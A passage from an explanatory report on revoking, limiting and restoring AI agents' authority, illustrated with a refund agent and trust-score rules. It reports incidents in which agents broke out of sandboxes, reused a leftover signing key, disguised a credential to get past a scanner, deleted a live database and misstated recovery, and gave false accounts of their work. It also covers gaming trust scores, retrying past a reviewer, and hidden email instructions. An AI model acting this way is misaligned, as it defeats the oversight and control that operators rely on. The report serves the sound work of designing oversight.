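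The agent shouldn't do this work itself, because its judgement is in question and the rule that stops it making payments would also stop it reversing them. The retailer needs a separate login for repairs, with access to the payment system and a person in charge of it. Automatic reversal, like that in Microsoft's toolkit, suits steps such as releasing a reserved item, but it can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

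Restarting can duplicate actions. Khan found that two of the frameworks, which share a design, resume an interrupted step from its beginning, so the agent repeats actions it had already completed in that step. The retailer can prevent double refunds by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

Few developers describe recovery or rollback well. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public papers and other materials about agents and found a clear account in two and a partial one in another 38. Some of the systems may have controls that their public materials don't mention, so a company buying an agent should ask the developer about them.

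Meanwhile, new complaints keep arriving. With the agent suspended, a day's cases take about 100 hours of work, or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. If the company has only two workers, they can clear 160 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 840. The company can't recruit and train the other 11 on the first afternoon, so it has to decide in advance who will step in and which customers come first, and give the substitutes logins and the refund policy ahead of time. The banks that are testing backups for fraud detection face the same problem with more at stake. Where a service cannot stop, Lu recommends having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

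### Measuring revocation with a drill

The retailer can measure how long revocation takes by running a drill at a quiet hour, using a test agent that sends a one-cent refund every second to an account the retailer owns. The test agent should send refunds through every route the real agent has, including its helpers and the retry queue. Someone then orders a stop, and the team watches the receiving account to see when the refunds stop.

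Liu and colleagues divide revocation into six stages. The login server records the revocation, queues a notice, and gets an acknowledgement. The receiver then stores the notice, every gateway enforces the revocation, and no further actions take effect. The following times are hypothetical results from a drill that recorded these stages.

| Event | Time after the order to stop |
|---|---|
| The login server records the revocation and queues the notices | 3 s |
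| The services acknowledge and store the notices | 5 s |
| The order database's gateway starts refusing requests | 8 s |
| The payment gateway starts refusing requests | 95 s |
| The last one-cent refund arrives, from the retry queue | 6 min 10 s |

Full revocation takes 6 minutes 10 seconds because the slowest route takes that long, although a manager who relied on the acknowledgements would report five seconds. At the worst-case rate of $8,000 an hour, the full delay would cost about $820.

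The team has to keep watching for longer than the longest delay in the system. If the agent can schedule refunds for the next night, an hour without activity proves little. The drill also tests only the routes on the team's list. Saul finds that companies' inventories often omit credentials that AI systems create, so the team should look for new credentials before each drill.

Zhu and Wang recommend three verdicts: the agent's authority has ended, it has not ended, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service doesn't respond, the evidence is insufficient, and the retailer should treat the agent's access to that service as active until someone has checked.

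At least one drill should start from an alert and involve the people on duty, with the automatic stop switched off. Most of OpenAI's delay on 20 September came after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, so a test of the software alone would have missed it. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI afterwards revised its procedures for intervening. Microsoft's workflow grades a failed kill switch as a high-severity incident, and a company should take a failed drill just as seriously.

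After a real revocation, these signs suggest that some of the agent's access remains:

- The bank or a database records an action under one of the old credentials.
- The login server issues a new token to the agent, or to something it started.
- A queue gets shorter although nobody has assigned a worker to it.
- The agent's program restarts, or its notes change.
- Another agent makes the same unusual error.
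- A gateway has not confirmed the new rule, or its logs have gone blank.
- The agent regains access by another route, as OpenAI's agents did in July on the day the company revoked their credentials.

If any of these appear, the team should reapply the emergency stop, extend it to everything that shares the route, and repeat the remaining steps.

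## Rules that lower and raise autonomy automatically

In a drill, payments may stop six minutes after someone orders it, but on a Sunday night it could take an hour for anyone to give the order. Software can reduce the agent's autonomy without waiting for a person if the company has written the rule beforehand. The software collects signals about the agent's work, turns them into a score or a count, and compares the result with a threshold. If the result crosses the threshold, the software changes what the policy engine permits and logs the change.

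For the refund agent, the signals could be staff corrections, payments the bank rejects, and complaints about wrong amounts. The rule might look like this:

```
once an hour:
    problems = known wrong refunds among the last 1,000
    score    = 1 - 10 × (problems / 1,000)

    if a critical event is unresolved:
        suspend the agent and page a person
    else if score < 0.70:
        require approval for every refund
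    else if score >= 0.85 and this rule added the approval:
        restore normal authority

    log the time, signals, score and any change
```

The score is 0.70 when 3% of refunds are wrong, close to the 3.3% at which reviewing every refund pays for itself. The condition "this rule added the approval" stops the software from lifting a restriction that a person imposed.

Reducing autonomy can also change the score even if the agent's error rate stays the same. If 3% of refunds are wrong, and complaints and bank rejections reveal only half of those errors, the score is 0.85. Once workers check every refund and catch 75% of the errors, it falls to about 0.78. The retailer should therefore base its return threshold on results from periods when staff were reviewing refunds, or the agent may never reach it.

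### Why one threshold makes authority flip

The rule needs separate thresholds for cutting and restoring authority because scores fluctuate. The table compares two versions of the rule on the same six scores.

| Score | Single threshold at 0.70 | Cut below 0.70, restore at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | Normal | Normal |
| 0.74 | Normal | Normal |
| 0.69 | Cut | Cut |
| 0.73 | Restored | Still cut |
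| 0.68 | Cut again | Still cut |
| 0.76 | Restored again | Still cut |
| **Changes** | **4** | **1** |

With a single threshold, the support team would have to start and stop reviewing refunds twice because of differences of a few hundredths in the score. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds for lowering and restoring autonomy hysteresis, and thermostats use the same method to avoid switching a boiler on and off every minute. The gap should be wider than the score's random variation. If 2.5% of refunds are wrong, the number in a sample of 1,000 typically varies by about five either way, which moves the score by 0.05, a third of a 0.15 gap.

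Slowing the changes down can also prevent flipping. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which covers how agents hand tasks to one another, suggests cooldown periods and limits on how fast an agent's reputation can change. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) smooths its trust score with a moving average, so each new score is a weighted mix of the old score and the latest result.

Smoothing also delays needed cuts. If the refund agent had a perfect record and then got every refund wrong, its score would not fall below 0.70 until the 31st wrong refund, even if staff noticed each error immediately.

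### A rule that cuts quickly and restores slowly

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule that reacts to sudden drops. It combines estimates of trust, stability and risk, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. If the score falls by more than 0.10 between two checks, the agent immediately drops to the level that matches its new score. To rise one level, it must score at least 0.05 above the top of its current band in three consecutive checks. Otherwise its level stays the same.

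For example, an agent with trust of 0.8, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 has a score of 0.60 and could hold level 3. If its trust falls to 0.5, its score falls to 0.45 and the agent immediately drops to level 2. It then needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.55 to return to level 3.

The researchers ran the rule on 100 simulated histories of 100 checks each. Conditions worsened at check 40 and began to recover at check 60. They compared the rule with several alternatives, including a symmetric rule that requires three consecutive checks to lower authority as well as to raise it. They later repeated the test with the same decline spread over several checks. In the table, an agent has excess authority when its level is higher than its current score justifies.

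| Average result | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the first cut, after a sudden decline | 0 | 2 |
| Checks from the start of recovery to the first rise | 10.72 | 17.14 |
| Checks with excess authority, out of 20: sudden decline | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| The same, with the decline spread over 5 checks | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| The same, with the decline spread over 20 checks | 15.89 | 9.85 |

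After a sudden decline, the asymmetric rule cut authority immediately. Even though it is meant to restore authority cautiously, it also began doing so sooner in about a third of the histories and tied with the other rule in the rest. The earlier increases probably occurred because the asymmetric rule sometimes cuts authority further, and an agent at a lower level needs a lower score for its first step up. The measure stops at that step, so it doesn't show whether agents regained all their authority sooner. The asymmetric rule also made 55.5% of its increases while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the other rule.

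The asymmetric rule failed when the decline was gradual. An agent whose score slid from 0.70 to 0.10 in steps of 0.06 would keep its original authority, because no single step exceeds 0.10. When the researchers spread the decline over 10 or 20 checks, the rule did not cut authority in any of the 100 histories. The refund agent could decline like this if customers gradually learned a wording that gets it to pay. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a cut for low scores, like the one in the retailer's rule, but they have not tested the combination.

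Agents with the same score can also have very different levels of authority under this rule. An agent with a score of 0.536 could be at level 0 or level 3, depending on its history. A manager should therefore check the current score as well as the level before assuming that an agent is in good condition.

The scores in these tests came from a simulator, with no AI agent involved, and the levels were not tied to real permissions. The weights and cut-offs were not fitted to data. The tests are good evidence of how the rule responds to a given series of scores, but a company would still have to check whether its own scores predict harm.

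### Evidence, categories and proof of work

Three other designs do not rely on one overall score. Shajari's trading system, described earlier, bases authority on whether the evidence supporting that authority still fits current conditions. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults at Microsoft Azure and can lose authority for one type of fault at a time. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes that coding agents earn each level of autonomy with proof that their work was checked.

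| Design | What lowers authority | What raises it | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | A sudden fall in the score | Three good checks in a row | Simulated scores |
| Shajari | Evidence that no longer fits current conditions | New or restored evidence, up to the owner's ceiling | Scripted scenarios with a simulated broker |
| Malik | Too many failures in one category or overall | A sustained period of good results | In production, but with no published results on demotions |
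| Khan and K S | Worse results in repeated tests or live work | Meeting the evidence targets for the next level | A monitoring prototype; the automatic changes are only a proposal |

In Shajari's main test, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market entered a state that the agent's evaluations had not covered, the software limited it to proposing simulated orders of up to $1,000. The agent regained its live authority when the market returned to a state the evaluations had covered. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy allowed live orders of up to $5,000, so how much the software reduces the agent's authority still depends on how much risk the owner has decided to accept.

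This design can reduce authority before anything goes wrong. If the retailer had tested its refund agent only with complete courier records, software could require approval as soon as records arrived with blanks. But someone has to list the assumption of complete records beforehand and detect when it fails. Shajari's test supplied the market change directly instead of requiring it to be detected, and it didn't cover cuts in authority based on the agent's own behaviour.

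Malik's system demotes an agent for one category of fault when its failure rate there passes a threshold within a set period. The retailer could similarly require approval for refunds on split orders while the agent continued to handle lost parcels alone. If failures rise across all categories, Malik's whole system can fall back to giving advice. A pattern of engineers overriding the agents also triggers a review.

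Malik reports that the agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults without help and that fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary. The paper doesn't give the thresholds or the number of demotions, so the results don't show how well the demotion rules work. Failure rates are especially hard to use for small categories. If the refund agent handles ten gift orders a week, one error is a 10% failure rate, so the rule should apply only after a minimum number of cases, unless the error is serious.

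Khan and K S, who work at Intel, first measured how often coding agents had any proof for their claims. In 45 working sessions, agents had marked 322 tasks complete after editing code. For 57.8% of these tasks, the work went unchecked between the edit and the claim. Their proposal would require proof for at least 95% of claims before agents could run sessions that build on each other's work. It would automatically demote an agent if, for example, a model upgrade made its results worse.

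All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the rate may be very different elsewhere. The prototype also detects only that a check ran, so an agent could fail a test and still get credit for proof. The researchers plan to fix this before anyone uses the evidence to grant more autonomy.

### Claude Code's fallback rule

Anthropic's Claude Code has a simple rule that lowers autonomy automatically. In auto mode, an automated reviewer checks riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Users can't change these thresholds. The total accumulates throughout the session and resets only when it triggers a pause.

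In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. In practice they tend to cluster, usually because the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. Asking the user is therefore sensible, since the user may recognise a server that the reviewer flagged as suspicious.

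The rule restricts the agent more slowly and restores its autonomy more quickly than the one Shihab and colleagues tested. The slower restriction is reasonable because the reviewer has already stopped each blocked action, and Claude can usually find a safer way to do the task. But the user can resume auto mode by approving a single action. Since users approve nearly every request, that is a weak test for an agent that has just made three dangerous attempts.

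An agent can also get past the reviewer by trying repeatedly. In Anthropic's study, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, an agent that made 20 independent dangerous attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts to do the same thing are probably not independent, but the limit of 20 still gives a persistent agent many chances.

Unattended runs now have less protection. Anthropic's original design ended a run at either limit if nobody was available to ask. In the current version, the action stays blocked but Claude keeps working. A company that runs Claude Code overnight should add its own rule to stop the run and alert someone.

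### When a score hides a serious act

A long record of good work can outweigh one very bad act. Suppose a company updates its trust scores by giving 90% of the weight to the old score and 10% to the latest result. If an agent with a perfect score of 1 deletes a customer database and gets a 0 for that action, its score falls only to 0.90. The score would drop below 0.70 only after four such acts in a row.

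Some scores become less sensitive as an agent gains experience. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a system that protects memory shared between agents, starts every agent with a trust score of 1 and blocks it from writing or deleting below 0.3. The system changes the score by

signal / (1 + 0.01 × number of earlier signals),

where a piece of flagged content counts as −0.03. A new agent would have to write about 26 pieces of flagged content in a row before the system blocked it. An agent with full trust and 1,000 earlier signals would need nearly 290. Experience is some evidence of reliability, but it is poor protection if an attacker takes over the agent or somebody changes its instructions.

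The remedy is to keep serious events out of the average. In the retailer's rule, a critical event suspends the agent regardless of its score. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly recommends that failures in critical, irreversible tasks lead to immediate termination or be escalated to a person. The company still has to recognise such an event when it happens.

### Agents that improve the score instead of the work

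An agent can raise its score by avoiding difficult work. Suppose the refund agent handles 900 easy cases with an error rate of 0.5% and 100 hard ones with an error rate of 10%. Its overall error rate is 1.45%. If it starts sending the hard cases to staff, the rate falls to 0.5%, although the agent has not improved at either kind of case. Software that uses only the overall rate might then let it handle larger refunds in the hard cases, where it makes the most errors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* identifies the same weakness in reputation systems where agents choose their own tasks.

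This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend it. If the support team edits the agent's instructions each week and keeps the changes that improve the score, the agent may eventually avoid every difficult case. Developers can produce the same result by training the agent on the score.

The retailer can make this harder by assigning cases at random, scoring easy and hard ones separately, and counting cases that the agent passes on. It should use the bank's records rather than the agent's own reports, and have staff recheck some cases without telling the agent which ones. These steps don't remove the problem entirely, because any fixed measure leaves out something that matters.

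An agent can also escape a bad score by returning under a new identity, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reputation systems need persistent identities. SuperLocalMemory gives newcomers full trust, so a demoted agent would regain it by taking a new name. The retailer should attach the score to the model version and instructions as well as to the individual copy, and give a replacement no more authority than the agent it replaces until someone has reviewed the change.

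### False alarms and outsiders who want a demotion

Rules that react strongly to single events have the opposite problem. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that checks each action an agent requests and keeps a trust score for it. The score starts at 0.8. Each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while each anomaly, including any request the gate refuses, cuts the score by 30%.

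Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third it is isolated. Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and the number of anomalies needed for isolation ranged from one to ten. A company therefore can't treat the default settings as a safe standard.

Recovery is slow. In the paper's sample policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of 0.8 to send money, and after a single false alarm it would need 79 normal results in a row to regain that permission. If the gate wrongly flagged 1% of a harmless agent's actions, the agent's score would average about 0.77, so it would often be unable to send money. An isolated agent can't take the actions that would restore its score, so a person has to release it.

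Slow recovery is reasonable after a real fault, but after a false alarm it only inconveniences the agent's users. When a reviewer confirms that an alarm was false, the system should remove it from the record and recalculate the score, so the agent doesn't have to earn the points back. Dismissing an alarm this way needs a written reason and a second reviewer's agreement, as in an audit. A company can also make its initial response to a single alarm milder. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included a blocked action, so demoting the agent after every blocked action would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

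Outsiders can deliberately trigger false alarms. An attacker might send the refund agent several emails with hidden instructions to change a customer's bank details. If the agent tried to follow three of them, AgentCap's default rule would isolate it, even though the gate had refused every attempt. A competitor might do this to disrupt the service, and a fraudster might do it in the expectation that tired staff would approve claims the agent would have refused.

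An agent that tries to follow hidden instructions has a weakness, so the company should not ignore alarms that outsiders cause. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends distinguishing an agent's own failures from malicious instructions when assigning responsibility. A good first response for the retailer would be to hold all cases from that sender and require approval wherever a customer's email contains similar wording. The retailer could also limit how far any one customer's reports can lower the score. Someone with many fake accounts could get around that limit, so a person should review any sudden cluster of complaints from new accounts.

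An attacker may instead want the agent to have more authority. A group of customers could make hundreds of small, honest claims to raise the agent's score, then submit large false ones once its refund limit goes up. A fixed ceiling on each refund keeps the possible gain low.

### Decisions that should stay with people

Software should be allowed to reduce the agent's autonomy automatically when the reduction is quick, reversible and safe for the people who depend on the agent. Where an abrupt stop could cause harm, the software should switch to the prepared backup or page a person.

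Raising autonomy needs more caution than lowering it. The software could end a small precautionary cut once the score has recovered and no incident remains open. The named person should decide after unexplained harm, a false report or tampering with a monitor, because a good score may come from the same faulty records or dishonest reports. That person needs to know how many clean runs would justify restoring autonomy, which depends on how rare the fault is.

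People should also decide what the agent may never do alone, however high its score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends explicit approval before an agent commits to irreversible or high-value transactions. So the refund agent's $200 limit should stay in place even after a month of perfect results, unless its owner separately decides to raise it.

Setting the thresholds means choosing how much harm to accept and who bears it. A return threshold of 0.85 allows 1.5% of refunds to be wrong. The retailer may be able to afford those errors, but a customer who needs the refund to pay rent may not. The agent's owner should approve these numbers and any later change to them. The agent must not have permission to edit the rule, its inputs or its log, because an agent that can lower its own return threshold can restore its own authority.

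## Deciding whether the restriction should become permanent

When the investigation ends, the agent's owner can restore its old authority, restore it with changes, make a limit permanent, or retire the agent. Suppose the refund agent paid dozens of false claims over one weekend because the courier's database returned blank delivery records, which the agent treated as lost parcels. The courier has since repaired the database, so the retailer could restore the agent as it was. But the database may fail again, so the retailer should also have the payment tool reject any claim with a blank record. The retailer has no reason to restrict the agent permanently or retire it.

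### Questions that decide the outcome

The owner needs to know whether the team has found the cause. A good test is whether the team can reproduce the fault. If the agent pays false claims in a test system when the courier records are blank, and stops when they are complete, the team knows what went wrong. An explanation that only fits the logs is weaker, because different faults can produce the same log.

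Who can repair a cause depends on where it lies. The retailer can correct its own instructions in an afternoon, but only the vendor can retrain the model. Serious incidents often have causes in several places. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face for trying to find hidden files and scoring code. The tasks also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The environment also had unknown software flaws and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

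The team also has to be able to test its fix. This is easy if the fix was to remove an impossible task, but much harder if it was to retrain the model to stop cheating, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

Finally, the owner has to judge how bad a recurrence would be with the remaining controls in place. The table combines these questions.

| Cause | Can the team fix it and test the fix? | Harm if it recurs | Outcome | Example |
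|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the agent, and gone | Yes | Tolerable | Restore | The bank has corrected a fault that rejected good payments |
| In the instructions, a tool or the environment | Yes | Tolerable | Restore with changes | The team rewrites the rule for split orders |
| In the model | Yes, by using another version | Tolerable | Retire that version and restore the agent with a tested one | A vendor's update made the agent overpay |
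| Known | No, but a limit would prevent the harm | Serious | Permanent restriction | Fraudsters keep finding new gift-card tricks |
| Unknown | No | Small and reversible | Restore with lower limits and closer monitoring | Three $20 overpayments remain unexplained |
| Unknown | No | Severe or irreversible | Permanent restriction, or retirement if the agent is useless without that authority | The agent deleted customer records |
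| A tendency in the model to deceive people or evade controls | Not convincingly | Severe | Retire | The agent hid payments from the log |

Whether to restore authority or remove it permanently also depends on its value. Let *V* be that value per year, *q* the chance that the fault recurs within a year, and *H* the harm if it does. Restoring the authority is better on average when *q* is less than *V*/*H*. Requiring approval for every refund costs the retailer $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. If the retailer's controls limit the loss from a recurrence to $2,000, it should restore the agent's authority even if it expects the fault to return every month.

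Suppose the agent can also delete customer records. This saves $5,000 of staff time a year, but losing all the records would cost $2 million. The retailer should restore the permission only if the yearly chance of a recurrence is below 0.25%. A trial of a few weeks is too short to show that the risk is that low, so the retailer should withdraw the permission permanently, even if engineers believe they have fixed the fault.

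### The models in OpenAI's July and September incidents

OpenAI retired the research model that drove the July break-in. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The company had never planned to release the model, so retiring it meant giving up research but no product.

According to OpenAI's technical report, by 23 July the company had shut down all work that used the model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, a day after the public update, it shut down another version from the same family that it had only just identified. It also moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. A company that retires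 a model therefore needs a list of every saved version and everything trained from it. Keeping the locked weights lets investigators continue studying the model, but someone could still steal them or put them back into use.

Repairing the environment would not have been enough. The agents that built the second message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. Wiping the server deleted the messages but did not undo what the model had learned in training.

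By contrast, OpenAI let customers keep using its commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though agents using it had also broken into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. OpenAI pointed out that those agents had run with reduced safeguards, and the test with ChatGPT's usual software suggests that safeguards make a large difference. The other model also did most of the damage. Still, the decision suited OpenAI's commercial interests, so it would be more convincing if an outside evaluator had confirmed that the safeguards were sufficient.

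The obvious fault in September was a gap in the environment's network filtering. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the agent. The company still decided not to resume training the model, even though the training process already penalised this behaviour, according to Business Standard. If the penalty was already correct, the developers had no obvious error in it to fix and test, though continued training might eventually have removed the behaviour.

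The agent's earlier steps also give reason for caution. When its search tool failed, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's data from an offline copy of the web and searched it for the answer. Closing the network gap does not address this behavior. Mediafax reports that OpenAI plans to start a new training run with additional alignment measures and testing.

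OpenAI also kept a limit on the environment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access barred. This limit applies whichever model OpenAI trains, so it remains useful if the next one has the same tendency. In a separate review, outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

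### Changing a model and bringing it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model that the company restored after changing it. The model works on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them.

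OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained the paused model to remember them better and added a monitor that reads the whole session. After testing these safeguards on earlier incidents, OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause but argues that monitoring is not a lasting solution for a model that breaks restrictions to finish its task, because such models will get better at escaping. Forgetting could explain the GitHub case, but it is a poor explanation for the split credential, since the model wrote that it was trying to get past the scanner. The memory training therefore probably left part of the problem in place, which makes limited access more appropriate than full access.

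A developer can also retire a model but keep its base model for later versions. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had gone beyond the work it was authorised to do and had sometimes given false accounts of its actions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and reward the correct behaviour in further training. This makes sense if the deception came from the later stages of training. But OpenAI still had to investigate the root cause, so it should test each new version for the same deception.

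Anthropic removed a fault in one model by going back to an earlier version. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently picked up the habit from training environments that did mention one. It was also earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version that predated both habits, and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning them.

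A rollback like this requires a saved version from before the fault, and it discards little training only if the developer notices the fault early. Anthropic didn't detect a tendency to cheat in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training, when a rollback would have discarded much more. A rollback also removes only what the model learned after the saved version. Mythos Preview was later one of the models that worked around obstacles on real websites. OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds for deciding whether to contain a training run immediately, correct it as it continues, or wait until the next run.

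### Replit's separation of test and live data

A permanent restriction can work even if nobody can explain or correct the agent's behaviour. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

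Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by live applications. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing any code. Replit kept the agent in service, and the separation had no planned end.

The restriction hinders the agent little because it can build and test most software with sample data. It also protects the live data even if the agent forgets, misunderstands or ignores an instruction. The retailer could likewise have its refund agent test any new procedure on invented customers.

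Separating the data does not make the agent more honest or obedient, so a developer who relies on its reports can still be misled. A user might also give the agent the live database's password or publish a faulty change it wrote. Replit could protect a particular set of data, but AI laboratories have a harder problem with models that tend to break restrictions, because the tendency is present wherever they use the model.

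### When an updated agent counts as the same agent

Vendors update models and companies edit instructions, so the retailer may be applying a restriction from March to an agent that has since changed several times. It has to decide whether the restriction still applies, and whether the old version's good record counts for the new one.

On 19 July, agents using another internal OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on the company's server, and used it to regain administrator access. This model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned model. OpenAI calls it a distinct model because it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The distinction is reasonable, but the model still attacked the same server. A company that wants to release a related model also has an interest in defining "the same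 model" narrowly. While containing the July incident, OpenAI used a broader definition and shut down the whole family of the model mainly responsible.

When an agent has changed, a company should use a broad definition of "the same agent" to decide whether a restriction still applies, and a narrow one to decide whether a clean record still counts. Keeping an unnecessary restriction on the refund agent for a week costs up to $2,800 in staff time, while relying on an outdated record could give payment authority to an agent that nobody has tested.

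| What changed | Old restriction | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's name, or the server it runs on | Stays | Carries over |
| A few lines of its instructions | Stays, unless the edit is the tested fix | Carries over for cases that the edit doesn't affect |
| It gained a new tool | Stays | Doesn't cover actions with that tool |
| The vendor updated the model | Stays until tests show that the fault has gone | Starts again |
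| The developer retrained it from an earlier version | Stays until tests show that the fault has gone | Starts again |
| The company replaced it with an unrelated model | Stays if it protects against any agent's mistakes, as Replit's does; otherwise the owner reconsiders it | Starts again |

Restrictions could pile up under this rule, since each version would inherit all the limits placed on earlier ones. The company can prevent this by recording the reason for each limit. If it barred the agent from handling split orders because the model miscalculated them, it can test the new model on those orders and lift the limit if the results are good.

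### Autonomy certificates

Certificates that apply only to a particular version of an agent are one way to manage such changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run, given its model, instructions, tools and operating environment. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written case, with evidence, that the agent will not act above that level. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator or a company, runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for changes to the agent or the evidence.

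Changing the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains a tool for editing a database may need approval in situations that the first tests didn't cover. The developer then has to repeat the procedure, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates.

The refund agent would need the faster review because its team edits the instructions every week. If each renewal took two weeks, the agent would never have a valid certificate. The retailer could require only a fixed set of automated tests for ordinary wording changes, and keep the full review for new models, tools and kinds of payment.

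A certificate also measures how independently the agent acts, not how well it acts. The agent could stay at level 4, asking for approval whenever it should, and still pay every false claim below $200. The retailer should therefore treat an incident as a reason to renew the certificate, even if neither the agent nor its environment has changed.

A company can use the idea without an outside certifier. It can list the approved model version, tools and instructions, and have the policy engine compare the list with what is running. If anything differs, the engine requires approval for every refund until someone has reviewed the change. The comparison would detect a vendor's model update only if the vendor reports the model version accurately.

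### Cruise's permits in California

California's suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise is a useful legal precedent for restricting a machine's autonomy. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a driver. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver on board, so the state reduced the cars' autonomy without banning them. The department said it suspended the permits mainly because the cars were unsafe on public roads and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

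The suspension had no fixed length, but the department gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before applying for reinstatement. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. The recall addressed the technical fault but not the department's concern about the company's honesty. When a company's agent has hidden something, regulators may likewise reasonably doubt the company's account of the repair.

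Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. The state had described the suspension as temporary, but it was still in effect when Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The department has since developed options between doing nothing and suspending a permit. Rules it first published in draft in April 2025 include limits on the number of cars or where they may drive. A regulator can impose such a limit on weaker evidence than a suspension would need, and can lift it one district at a time. The comparison is imperfect because companies need a permit to put driverless cars on the road but generally don't need one to use a refund agent.

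### How temporary limits become permanent

A restriction can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The manager who imposed it may change jobs, and the support team may get used to approving every refund. Anyone who lifts the restriction risks blame if the fault returns, while the harm from keeping it is spread over many small delays. If the retailer forgets about the approval requirement for four months, it will spend about $48,000 on unnecessary reviews.

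A limit can also last because the work needed to lift it has no deadline. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had resumed some training after the July incident but was keeping its largest planned runs on hold. OpenAI later said it wanted more evidence of alignment first but gave no date for deciding. At the end of August, Anthropic was likewise keeping some high-risk training environments paused until someone reviewed them by hand. Waiting for evidence is reasonable, but without a date, stalled work can go unnoticed.

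If a company makes every restriction expire automatically, an agent could regain its authority before anyone has repaired the fault. American courts have a reason for automatic expiry that doesn't apply to agents. When a federal judge grants a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order must normally expire within 14 days unless there is good cause to extend it. That deadline protects someone who has had no chance to object, and an agent has no comparable claim to its authority.

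The table compares the options for the refund agent, assuming that the limit requires approval for every refund and that there is still a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $8,000 an hour.

| Rule | What happens if nobody acts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The agent regains its authority | $800 an hour until someone stops a recurring fault |
| Automatic continuation | The limit stays | $400 a day, possibly for years |
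| Review date that forces a decision | The limit stays, and software alerts a senior manager | $400 a day until someone decides |

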